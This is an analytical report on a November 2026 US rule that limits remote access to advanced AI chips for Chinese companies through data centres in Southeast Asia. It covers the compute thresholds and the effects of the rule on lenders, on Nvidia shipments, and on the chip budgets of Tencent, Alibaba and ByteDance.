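The GB300 reaches the threshold soonest because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. That speed helps inference much more than it helps most training, so the formula somewhat overstates how much training a GB300 can do compared with an H100.

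The threshold of 758 H100s is very low by the standards of the big Chinese companies. The best estimates put the capacity they rent abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than 1,300 times as much. A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about 1 megawatt of electricity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had allowed larger quantities in an earlier rule, though for a different purpose. The Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had an exception that let each small buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to the text BIS published. That would have been about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half as high, but it counts only the computing power that goes to Chinese and other embargoed customers.

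A laboratory can still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 758 of these chips, the same run would have taken roughly five months instead of two. By late 2026 that would have been too slow for a company trying to match the best American models, but a smaller laboratory could use such a cluster to adapt an existing model or test ideas.

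### Adding data centres together

The rule also adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This is meant to stop operators from staying below the threshold by dividing a large customer's work among several buildings.

For example, an operator might have three halls in Johor, each providing Alibaba with 300 H100s. Each hall supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit. If the operator runs the halls as one system, their combined total is 14.2 million TPP and the control applies.

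A laboratory could rent 700 H100s from one company in Johor and 700 from an unconnected company in Jakarta without exceeding the limit at either site. It would struggle to train one large model across both sites, because the chips need to exchange corrections quickly, but it could train a model at one and run experiments at the other.

This workaround helps small laboratories much more than the biggest companies. To replace a million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, each kept just under the limit. A cautious operator would also count all its Chinese customers at a site together, so ten small clients could put it over the limit even if none came close alone.

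Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether regulators might count them as one, and to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how computing power is added up. Many cloud companies routinely link their sites so that customers don't notice when one fails, so the definition of a link could determine whether an operator needs a licence.

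### The five countries

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS's stated reason is a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips will be moved on from these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

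Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, don't need this second licence for chips they will use themselves, as long as they report regularly, which Stan says means monthly. The exclusion gives Microsoft or Amazon a clear advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which has to wait for a licence before it can install the same servers.

However, it does not exempt American companies from the first requirement. Section 744.24 still applies if Amazon wants to sell computing power in Malaysia to a large Chinese customer. Some examples show how the two requirements apply together to newly supplied chips.

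| Planned use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys Blackwell servers for local banks | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company buys the same servers for its Malaysian site, with no Chinese customers | No, if the reports are filed |
| The American company uses that site to give Alibaba 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese operator gives Alibaba 2,000 H100s in Tokyo | Yes, because of the customer |
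| The Japanese operator gives Alibaba 500 H100s and has no other Chinese customers | No |
| An American cloud company gives Alibaba 2,000 H100s in Texas | No, because nobody exports the chips |

The last example is the domestic loophole that the Carnegie Endowment had warned about. The November rule does not stop American cloud companies from accepting such customers. The companies might still refuse them for political reasons, and American data centres were already short of capacity.

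### Service that began before the rule

Controls on new shipments would do little about the servers already in Johor. The rule covers them by treating a change in a chip's use as a kind of transfer. If a data centre bought chips to serve local customers, its owner or operator must get a licence before it starts providing large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

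Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a less definite threat than a fine or an order to shut down.

That threat could still be very effective. An operator with 5,000 Hopper chips will want Blackwell and Rubin chips later, and a company cut off from American suppliers would lose its other customers too. But an operator that plans to run its current machines until they wear out could decide that three more years of rent from a Chinese client are worth more than the right to buy new chips.

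Operators must obtain the licence by the deadline, so applying by then may not be enough. BIS says it will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to Chinese companies that want to own restricted chips abroad. In theory, a Malaysian operator could get permission to let ByteDance use machines that ByteDance could not buy. But the rule's stated purpose is to "undermine" such companies' access to large amounts of computing power, so operators had little reason to count on approval.

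#### Shopping and short video

Section 744.24 doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products to show an online shopper or which video to play next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as training or running advanced models.

The exception could greatly benefit ByteDance. TikTok depends on recommendations, and ByteDance reportedly used its space at DayOne for video and e-commerce. Alibaba's shopping sites abroad also need recommender systems. Both companies can keep using large numbers of Nvidia chips for this work if they can convince the operator, and perhaps BIS, that they are using the chips for this purpose.

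Proving it may be difficult, because the same H100 can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another, and cloud operators usually avoid looking at their customers' code and data. An operator could look for indirect signs. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them, while the load from recommendations rises and falls with users' daily activity. But training a recommender system can also occupy a big cluster for a long time. The exception probably gives ByteDance a good deal of freedom if it complies, and would also give it a plausible excuse if it broke the rule.

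#### Were the old rentals legal?

BIS still treats the older rentals as an open matter. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. This worries operators because they can't now apply for a licence for something they did in 2025. If the government's reading is right, some may have broken the law while relying on the government's published opinions.

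Such an argument could arise from the wording of an older licence requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters, even outside China. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips to fulfil a contract with a Chinese company, one could argue that they were for either the operator, which owned them, or the customer, which used them. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the first reading. A prosecutor might reply that a cluster built to a single Chinese customer's order was a disguised sale.

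The government had already confused the industry about the 2023 requirement. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence system. Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along.

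Nobody seems to know how many chips Chinese-owned companies outside China bought that year, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The May guidance reassured "bona fide operators" that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". After November, an operator with Chinese clients could no longer rely on that assurance without a lawyer's advice.

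### What became of the capacity reserved in the days before

Companies that had rushed to reserve capacity between 12 and 16 November now had to check how many chips they had booked and whether those chips were already running. The smallest reservations were probably safe. If a start-up had taken 200 H100s at a site with few other Chinese customers, the operator would stay below the threshold and could continue without a licence, provided the operator already had the chips.

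Larger reservations had much less value. The 1,000 Blackwell chips in the invented reservation have a combined TPP of at least 36 million, three times the limit. If the customer had started using them before 19 November, the operator could keep serving it until February while seeking a licence. That would give the customer up to 90 days, enough for a training run like DeepSeek's V3 if the cluster was ready and nothing went wrong. A laboratory in this position had a strong reason to start its most important run at once.

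The 90-day period is for data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Any other operator that had installed the chips but not begun the service would need a licence before it started. A data centre that qualified for the period might try to add a new client during the 90 days, but this would be risky, since the rule refers to continuing a service and an official could treat the new contract as a new service.

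Reservations for chips that had not yet left the supplier were in the worst position. The supplier now needed a licence if it knew about the Chinese customer, and a contract with that customer would be strong evidence that it knew. For sites in Malaysia or Singapore, a non-American operator needed a licence anyway. The 90 days allowed for getting a licence apply to existing data-centre services, although Johnson writes that they apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

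The best reservation would therefore have been for a cluster that was already installed, with service starting before Thursday, but few companies could have arranged one in four days. For companies without one, the outcome depended on the contract clause about changes in the law.

### A rule written outside Commerce

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release dated Sunday, 15 November, describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think-tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

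Commerce officials may have used the statement to disown the result. Even so, BIS has to decide the licence applications, answer companies' questions and find violators, so the administration had put officials who reportedly resisted tougher controls in charge of carrying out this one.

The government also skipped the usual first stage of rule-making, in which an agency publishes a proposal and waits for comments. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, though the agency can revise it later. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, about a month before the deadline for existing services. BIS could then change the threshold or clarify what counts as a link, but an operator with Chinese customers has to prepare its application under the November text.

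The rule will also make it harder for Chinese chip designers, who might have benefited from the new limits on access to Nvidia's chips, to have their accelerators made outside China. Factories abroad that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are restricted data-centre chips, and BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption.

### Whether the rule can work

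Supporters in Congress welcomed the rule the day it came out. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called it "an important step" and said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Rhodium Group considers the rule BIS's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term.

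The best argument for the design is that it uses operators' need for future chips to control who uses their present ones, which Washington can't easily see. US officials have no right to inspect a Thai data centre's customer records, but a Thai operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has to tell its supplier, and perhaps BIS, who its customers are. The licence applications should also give Washington its first systematic information about how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, at least from the operators who comply.

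Governments have a similar reason to cooperate. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia sells a lot to the United States, so import restrictions could cost it more than losing some data-centre tenants. But the threat may be hard to carry out, because it would also hurt American companies that have built heavily there.

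The rule will be hard to enforce. Officials will have to identify the customers behind shell companies and resellers, distinguish recommendation systems from language models, and decide when two data centres count as one. Chinese companies can also avoid the rule lawfully by renting small amounts of computing power or by renting inside the United States. The rule does not directly address chips already smuggled into China.

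Rhodium holds that any coherent policy must close the routes through smuggling and unregulated remote access, and enforce that closure. It tests two policies that Washington could add to this. In one, the government lets Chinese companies rent computing power from big American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030.

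| Policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, no H200s | 17 times | 5 times |

These scenarios rest on assumptions about factories that don't yet exist, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact numbers, which are not very reliable. Strict enforcement makes a very large difference if China struggles to produce its own chips, and a much smaller one if it succeeds. The long-term effect of the November rule may therefore depend at least as much on how many chips Huawei and its manufacturers can make as on inspections in Johor.

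Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could approve rentals to Chinese customers by American cloud companies and refuse those by other companies, or refuse them all, without changing the rule. The president could also use the licences in bargaining with Beijing, and the rule came out days before he left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely be unable to commit fully to either policy.

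On 23 November, Rhodium reports, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian entities, all suspected offenders, on the Entity List. That was simpler than policing rentals, because officials only had to name the companies. It would be harder to handle the first applications from ordinary operators, whose Chinese customers had rented computing power legally until the rule took effect or, if BIS was right about the past, had always been on weaker legal ground than everyone thought.

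## Loans, deliveries and landlords in South-east Asia after the rule

Lenders and suppliers acted without waiting for Washington to refuse a licence. In the two weeks after the November rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly stopped server deliveries to four South-east Asian countries, and banks delayed loans to companies whose data centres served ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. DayOne, ByteDance's main landlord in the region, began removing a tenant that the US government had blacklisted.

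### Servers that did not ship

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. At least two of those partners, Dell and Supermicro, told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was permanent or would end once Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply.

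If the halt covered every buyer, it went further than the rule, which still lets American companies bring chips into these countries for their own use if they file reports, and lets other buyers seek a licence. But Nvidia had good reason to be careful. A supplier can be punished for ignoring signs that a customer is Chinese, and US officials were already asking what Nvidia's managers had known about Megaspeed. Stopping all orders is also quicker than investigating each one.

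When servers arrive late, an operator's income is delayed, because its client will not usually pay rent for chips that haven't arrived. Meanwhile, the operator may already be paying for a hall and a power connection. The delay is also a problem for anyone who has lent the operator money, since repayment may depend on that income.

### Four loans worth $7.8 billion

Banks had held back billions of dollars in loans linked to the big Chinese technology companies, according to *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (El Financiero, 2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report of 25 November, which described four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion. Three were for Bridge Data Centres, Aolani and Digital Halo. The fourth was evidently the $300 million loan to GMI Cloud reported in *US chip curbs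 trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026), since it brings the total to $7.75 billion.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres (owned by Bain Capital) | Up to $6.6 billion, for sites in Malaysia | ByteDance | Some held off to make further checks |
| Aolani (Singapore cloud company) | $480 million | ByteDance | Paused it; several banks were reassessing |
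| Digital Halo (backed by Partners Group) | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined; others were reviewing |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million, for chips at a Thai site | Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

The total overstates the freeze. Bridge's loan makes up 85% of it, counted at the $6.6 billion it could eventually reach, and some of Bridge's lenders had only delayed a decision. The two outright refusals were for the smallest loans, and nobody had reported a cancelled deal by 29 November.

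Even the bank's refusal to join Digital Halo's loan may not have reduced the amount the company could borrow. The loan was fully underwritten, which means the arranging banks promise the whole sum and then look for other lenders to take shares of it. If the bank that declined had only been asked to take a share, Digital Halo could still get the full sum, and the arrangers would keep more of the risk.

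Aolani was in a weaker position. Bloomberg had reported on 18 November that Aolani's loan was frozen and that five lenders were discussing whether to pull out. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, was the loan's lead arranger. GMI Cloud had been trying since September to raise money for chips that Tencent would use in a building run by the landlord STT GDC, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia partner GMI Cloud seeks US$300 million loan to buy chips* (2026).

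The caution also affected existing loans. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks began reviewing their data-centre clients. Banks that wanted to sell part of their exposure struggled to find buyers, and DBS's plan to transfer the risk on about $1 billion of loans slowed, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. In such a deal, a bank keeps the loans but pays investors to bear some of the losses, which frees it to lend more. If these deals stall, banks may have less to lend to other data centres, including those with no Chinese customers.

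### Why export controls are a lender's problem

A bank that lends to a data centre gets its money back only if the US government allows the servers to be delivered and the main customer to keep using them, even though the bank itself exports nothing.

As a made-up but plausible example, suppose an operator borrows $300 million at 10% interest to buy servers and repays the principal in four equal yearly instalments. In the first year it owes the bank $105 million, including interest. Its Chinese client pays $150 million in rent, and electricity, space and staff cost $25 million, which leaves $125 million for the bank. Now suppose the client has to leave at the start of the year, and the operator takes six months to find new customers, who pay 30% less. Its rent for the year falls to $52.5 million, which leaves $27.5 million after the same costs to cover the $105 million payment.

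The bank could seize the servers, but anyone who wanted them for Chinese customers would face the same rule. A loan to a landlord such as Bridge is backed by better collateral, because a building holds its value better than chips do.

Lenders can also break the law themselves, because US export regulations forbid anyone to finance a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The November rule presumes that exporters know of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it. According to Faisal, the law firm Katten told clients that the mix of customers was a bigger risk than a site's location, and advised lenders to write export-control checks into their loan documents.

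### What the new terms do

Citigroup and JPMorgan had already added wording to Bridge's proposed loan that makes the borrower responsible for following US export controls and the rules on blacklisted companies, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Sources told Bloomberg that the wording was more specific than the usual sanctions terms.

Such a clause makes a breach of American export rules a breach of the loan contract, so the bank could declare a default even while Bridge was making every payment on time. A lender that declares a default can normally refuse to advance more money, demand immediate repayment and, if the borrower can't pay, take the property that secures the loan. Many loan contracts also treat a default on one large loan as a default on the borrower's others, so one export violation could put several of a company's loans in default.

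Banks rarely go that far with a borrower that can pay. The threat is more useful for making the borrower remove a tenant or accept stricter terms. Whether the clause also covered violations by tenants would matter a great deal to Bridge, since a landlord doesn't control how tenants use their chips. The documents could still change when Bloomberg reported on them.

The clause is weak evidence of the November rule's effect, because the two banks had drafted it before the news of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. They had a more specific reason for caution, because a $2.8 billion loan in 2025 had gone to an operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026, after the US government began investigating the company, and replaced it with the cloud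 provider Zenlayer.

On 18 November, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms, and said that American banks had more to lose. By early December, Singapore's United Overseas Bank (UOB), the Dutch bank ING and the French bank Natixis were questioning a borrower about US licences, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne.

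Manoj Purush, managing partner of the law firm Reed Smith's Singapore office, told Reuters that lenders might now refuse to release money for chips until the borrower showed them a US licence. Data-centre operators might ask customers to name everyone who would use the computing power, report changes in ownership or use, and help with licence applications. Two other people said lenders might cancel a signed loan if the borrower had not yet drawn the money and failed to get a licence.

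This could leave a small operator stuck, because the bank wants to see a licence before it pays, while a supplier may not want to apply for one for a customer that can't yet pay. Purush also pointed out that losing a contract could cost an operator much more than the exit fee, because it might still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

### Borrowers outside the first four

The most surprising delay involved Zankore, an Indonesian cloud venture of Nvidia itself, Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. The banks were Citigroup, ING, Natixis, UOB and QNB, according to Tjaardstra (2026), in *Zankore lands $3.1bn syndicated loan for AI infrastructure buildout*.

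After the rule, all of them except QNB were reportedly asking whether Zankore could lawfully bring the chips to Indonesia and sell remote access to them. They were also considering what would happen if Washington delayed, denied or later withdrew a licence. Efforts to bring in more lenders had stalled, and Zankore had not drawn any of the money. These details come from two unnamed people, and none of the companies would comment.

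The four borrowers in Bloomberg's reporting all had large Chinese customers. The reports on Zankore mention no such customer, but it still needs a licence for its chips simply because they are going to Indonesia. Its difficulties suggest that the country restrictions could also delay projects meant for local users.

PaleBlueDot, a company based in Palo Alto, California, was seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea. South Korea is not one of the five countries on the list, but the site was meant to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, so lenders were asking whether it needed a licence anyway. If the platform plans to use the chips only to recommend posts, the exception for recommender systems might apply.

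### DayOne drops Speedmatrix

The blacklisting of Megaspeed forced landlords to act on a specific tenant. On 23 November, BIS filed the rule adding the company and six related entities to the Entity List, for publication in the US Federal Register two days later, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry confirmed that the list included two Malaysian companies, MSFusion and Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix is the Megaspeed subsidiary that had received money from a company owned by Alibaba. Mustaffa counts a third Malaysian company, PT Megaspeed International, but "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company, so the ministry's count is probably right.

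DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). It promised to finish within 90 days. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the situation, and DayOne did not respond to a request for comment.

Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity DayOne had in service. That is enough to power almost 13,000 H100s, about 17 times the number that triggers the November rule. The lease alone doesn't show how many chips Speedmatrix had installed.

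The Entity List restricts supplies of American technology to a listed company, but does not by itself cancel a lease on a building. DayOne had other reasons to act fast, because it depended on banks that were already nervous and it had put its American stock-market listing on hold. People familiar with the matter said DayOne would have to cut every link to Megaspeed before investors would consider it again, perhaps in 2027. Losing Speedmatrix would cost DayOne far less rent than losing ByteDance.

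### Malaysia and its neighbours

Within a day of the blacklisting, Malaysia's government had its investment agency advise every data center operator in the country to refuse space and services to the seven listed companies. The trade ministry said Malaysia would not become "a channel to circumvent export controls" and promised action against anyone who had broken the law. Hürriyet Daily News reported the announcement on 24 November in *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

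Malaysia gave up little by cooperating in this way. The advice covered seven companies and did not apply to the country's many other Chinese tenants, including ByteDance and Alibaba. It also gave the government evidence of cooperation to show Washington, which had threatened to penalise countries that tolerated evasion.

Malaysia had a lot of investment to protect. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit. Early in November its investment minister counted 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is roughly ten times Johor's contracted capacity, so it presumably includes a lot of electricity for data centres that hadn't been built yet.

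These totals do not show how much of the business depends on Chinese customers. American companies were the largest foreign investors in Malaysia across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. But DayOne, which is based in Singapore, gets most of its revenue from the Chinese company ByteDance.

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32% of the working capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. She puts the share above 45% in each of Malaysia and Thailand. These estimates cover whole data centres, including ones that mostly store videos or run shopping sites, so the share of capacity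 that needs a licence could be much smaller.

The region's banks are exposed as well. They provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans made to South-east Asian data centres since 2023, compared with 19% from European banks and 12% from Chinese ones. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of loans by Chinese and South-east Asian banks to projects that relied heavily on Chinese owners and tenants, but she attributes this to scarce data. Chinese banks had also pledged $18.9 billion to a loan for ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in the region. Those banks can seek repayment from ByteDance even if one of the sites fails.

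A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed person's guess, and some of those projects might have failed anyway. In July, S&P Global Ratings had already described Malaysia's data-centre industry as in "reset mode" while the country expanded its power and water supplies, according to Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026). S&P thought developers would need about $20 billion over three years for buildings and equipment, which would be harder to raise from cautious banks.

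Thailand had also begun to slow new projects before the rule. It had 42 data centres in February, with about 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion) invested in them. In October a government committee announced minimum requirements, including for location and water use, and said it might accept new applications in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). A drop in Thai approvals that winter would therefore be poor evidence of the American rule's effect.

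### Who might be spared

Many data centres in the region could suffer little damage. 황 points out that an operator with a broad range of customers, such as the big American technology companies, can make up for lost Chinese business. Industry sources told Mustaffa much the same about sites with established clients and a wider range of services. American cloud companies might also want the space Chinese tenants leave. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that investors had become "more selective" but had not left.

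The argument is stronger for landlords than for companies that own chips. A landlord with an American tenant needs no licence, because the tenant brings its own servers. A Malaysian operator that rents chips to local hospitals and banks has no Chinese customers to lose, but it still needs a licence to buy more hardware, and Nvidia's halt could delay its orders. Zankore's lenders evidently didn't consider a project safe just because it had well-known backers.

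Nvidia can make some of these loans less risky. It has offered to guarantee customers' debts, support the resale value of chips or rent computing power itself. These promises help a bank if demand falls or the chips become outdated quickly. They are less useful if Washington blocks the chips' export to the country, unless Nvidia also agrees to cover that risk.

Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were not pulling back from Asian data centres, because the loans could still be lucrative. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of how lending changed afterwards.

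S&P's analysts wrote on 24 November that operators and banks would probably hesitate over new projects even if the US government reversed the rule the next day, Faisal reports. Loan bankers in Singapore expected financing for chips in South-east Asia to slow for six to twelve months. A slowdown that long would hold back new capacity well after 17 February, the deadline for existing data centres to have their licences.

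## How Chinese companies changed their plans, 18 November to early December

While banks in Singapore reconsidered their loans to data centres, the Chinese customers of those data centres were revising their plans for 2027. Tencent expected its next large model to take longer, and Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Huang's return to Nvidia on 23 November did little to change these plans, because the November rule stayed in force and Nvidia had become more cautious about China.

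### Tencent's next model

Tencent presented its quarterly results on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training would suffer and that the company might take longer to release the next version of Hunyuan, its main AI model. He said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." According to the technology news site TMTPost, Lau added that the limits affected both the computing power Tencent rented and what it built for itself.

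Tencent had been releasing models quickly, so a delay should be easy to spot. According to *小微日活3000万* (2026), from the Chinese technology blog 卫夕指北, the company released a preview of Hunyuan's third generation in late April and the full version in July, then a preview of the fourth on 28 August and the full version on 4 November. Investors had expected the fifth generation around the turn of the year.

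James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could now run inference very effectively on a surprisingly small number of domestic chips. Tencent therefore expected no immediate harm to its cloud revenue. It could also partly ease its training problem by using Nvidia chips in China for training once it no longer needed them to answer users' questions.

Tencent's accounts also show that it had been securing computing power long before the scandal. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Tencent therefore paid about 86 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) in advance that quarter, which ended on 30 September, a month before the first New York Times story about Huang. Mitchell called the payments of the second and third quarters abnormally high and said Tencent had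 now signed the long-term contracts it wanted. 卫夕指北 does not break the sum down by country or type of chip, so the share spent on renting computing power overseas is unknown.

Mitchell said Tencent was leaving some of those contracts because of the recent changes, and that some of the prepaid money might come back in later quarters. A customer of Tencent's size can probably negotiate better terms than a start-up can.

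### Alibaba's data-centre target

On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its goal of running more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. He blamed large changes in computing policy in different regions and said capital spending might also fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. The assessment was preliminary, and Wu gave no new figure.

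Wu had announced the goal only two months earlier, on 22 September (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). Goldman Sachs and other forecasters put Alibaba's cloud capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts at the time, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*. Alibaba could cut the target by a quarter and still have to build two or three times what it already had. The remark matters mainly because it suggests that the company no longer knew how much it could build abroad.

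Wu was much more confident about chips than Lau. Alibaba was already training the next generation of its Qwen model on processors from T-Head, its own chip unit, and expected them to support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. After 2027, T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips. Alibaba would also buy chips for inference from other Chinese companies.

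The promise for early 2027 depends on T-Head's Zhenwu V900, a chip that was due to enter mass production that same quarter. Alibaba says the V900 has three times the computing power of its predecessor, the M890. Even if the chip performs as planned, Alibaba will need many thousands of them working together reliably before it can train a leading model without Nvidia.

Accounts of the call differ on how this affected Alibaba's business. Yicai Global reported that the cloud unit's growth target for the next financial year remained 30% to 45%, while Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported that Alibaba had lowered its short-term expectations for cloud growth because of the chip controls. The two outlets may have compared Wu's remarks with different earlier forecasts. They agree that Alibaba was not promising a quick acceleration. Wu expected growth of more than 50% to return only in the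 second half of 2028.

The reports also conflict on spending. Yicai Global says Alibaba is moving past its heaviest period of investment, whereas TMTPost says Wu called 2027 and the first half of 2028 its biggest phase of sustained investment. TMTPost's account fits better, since Alibaba is about to buy large numbers of its own chips.

### Moving the 2027 budgets

By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were redirecting part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The three companies did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

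| Company | Planned Nvidia spending, 2027 | What may move | Domestic suppliers likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | At least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) | Up to half; most of it if Tencent loses all access to Nvidia | Enflame, a chipmaker it backs; Huawei stays its largest |
| Alibaba | More than Tencent, for overseas spending alone | A part, still undecided | T-Head |
| ByteDance | Not reported | A part, still undecided | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

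Tencent's budget is the only one with a figure, 30 billion yuan, which comes from one source. Half of that would be 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. The actual sum could be larger, because the 30 billion is for Nvidia chips, while the money that may move comes from a budget that also covers renting and related hardware.

This is not a large amount for Tencent, which paid out 65.1 billion yuan in capital spending in the third quarter alone, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Its Nvidia budget for the whole year is less than half of that. But a few billion yuan of extra orders could transform a small chipmaker such as Enflame.

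The budget also adds to the suspicion that the three companies ordered far more workstation cards than they expected to receive. An equal third of October's $35 billion order book would be nearly $12 billion, more than twice what Tencent reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027, although Tencent's share may have been smaller than a third and its budget was "at least" 30 billion yuan.

Domestic chipmakers will not get all the money that Nvidia loses. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. A company that can't get enough chips of any kind may spend less. The three companies were also waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the rule, so they could still move the money back to Nvidia.

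### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

The companies were losing their official supply of Nvidia chips inside China too. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress did not say why or when the shipments had stopped, or whether they would resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left sales of these chips in China out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

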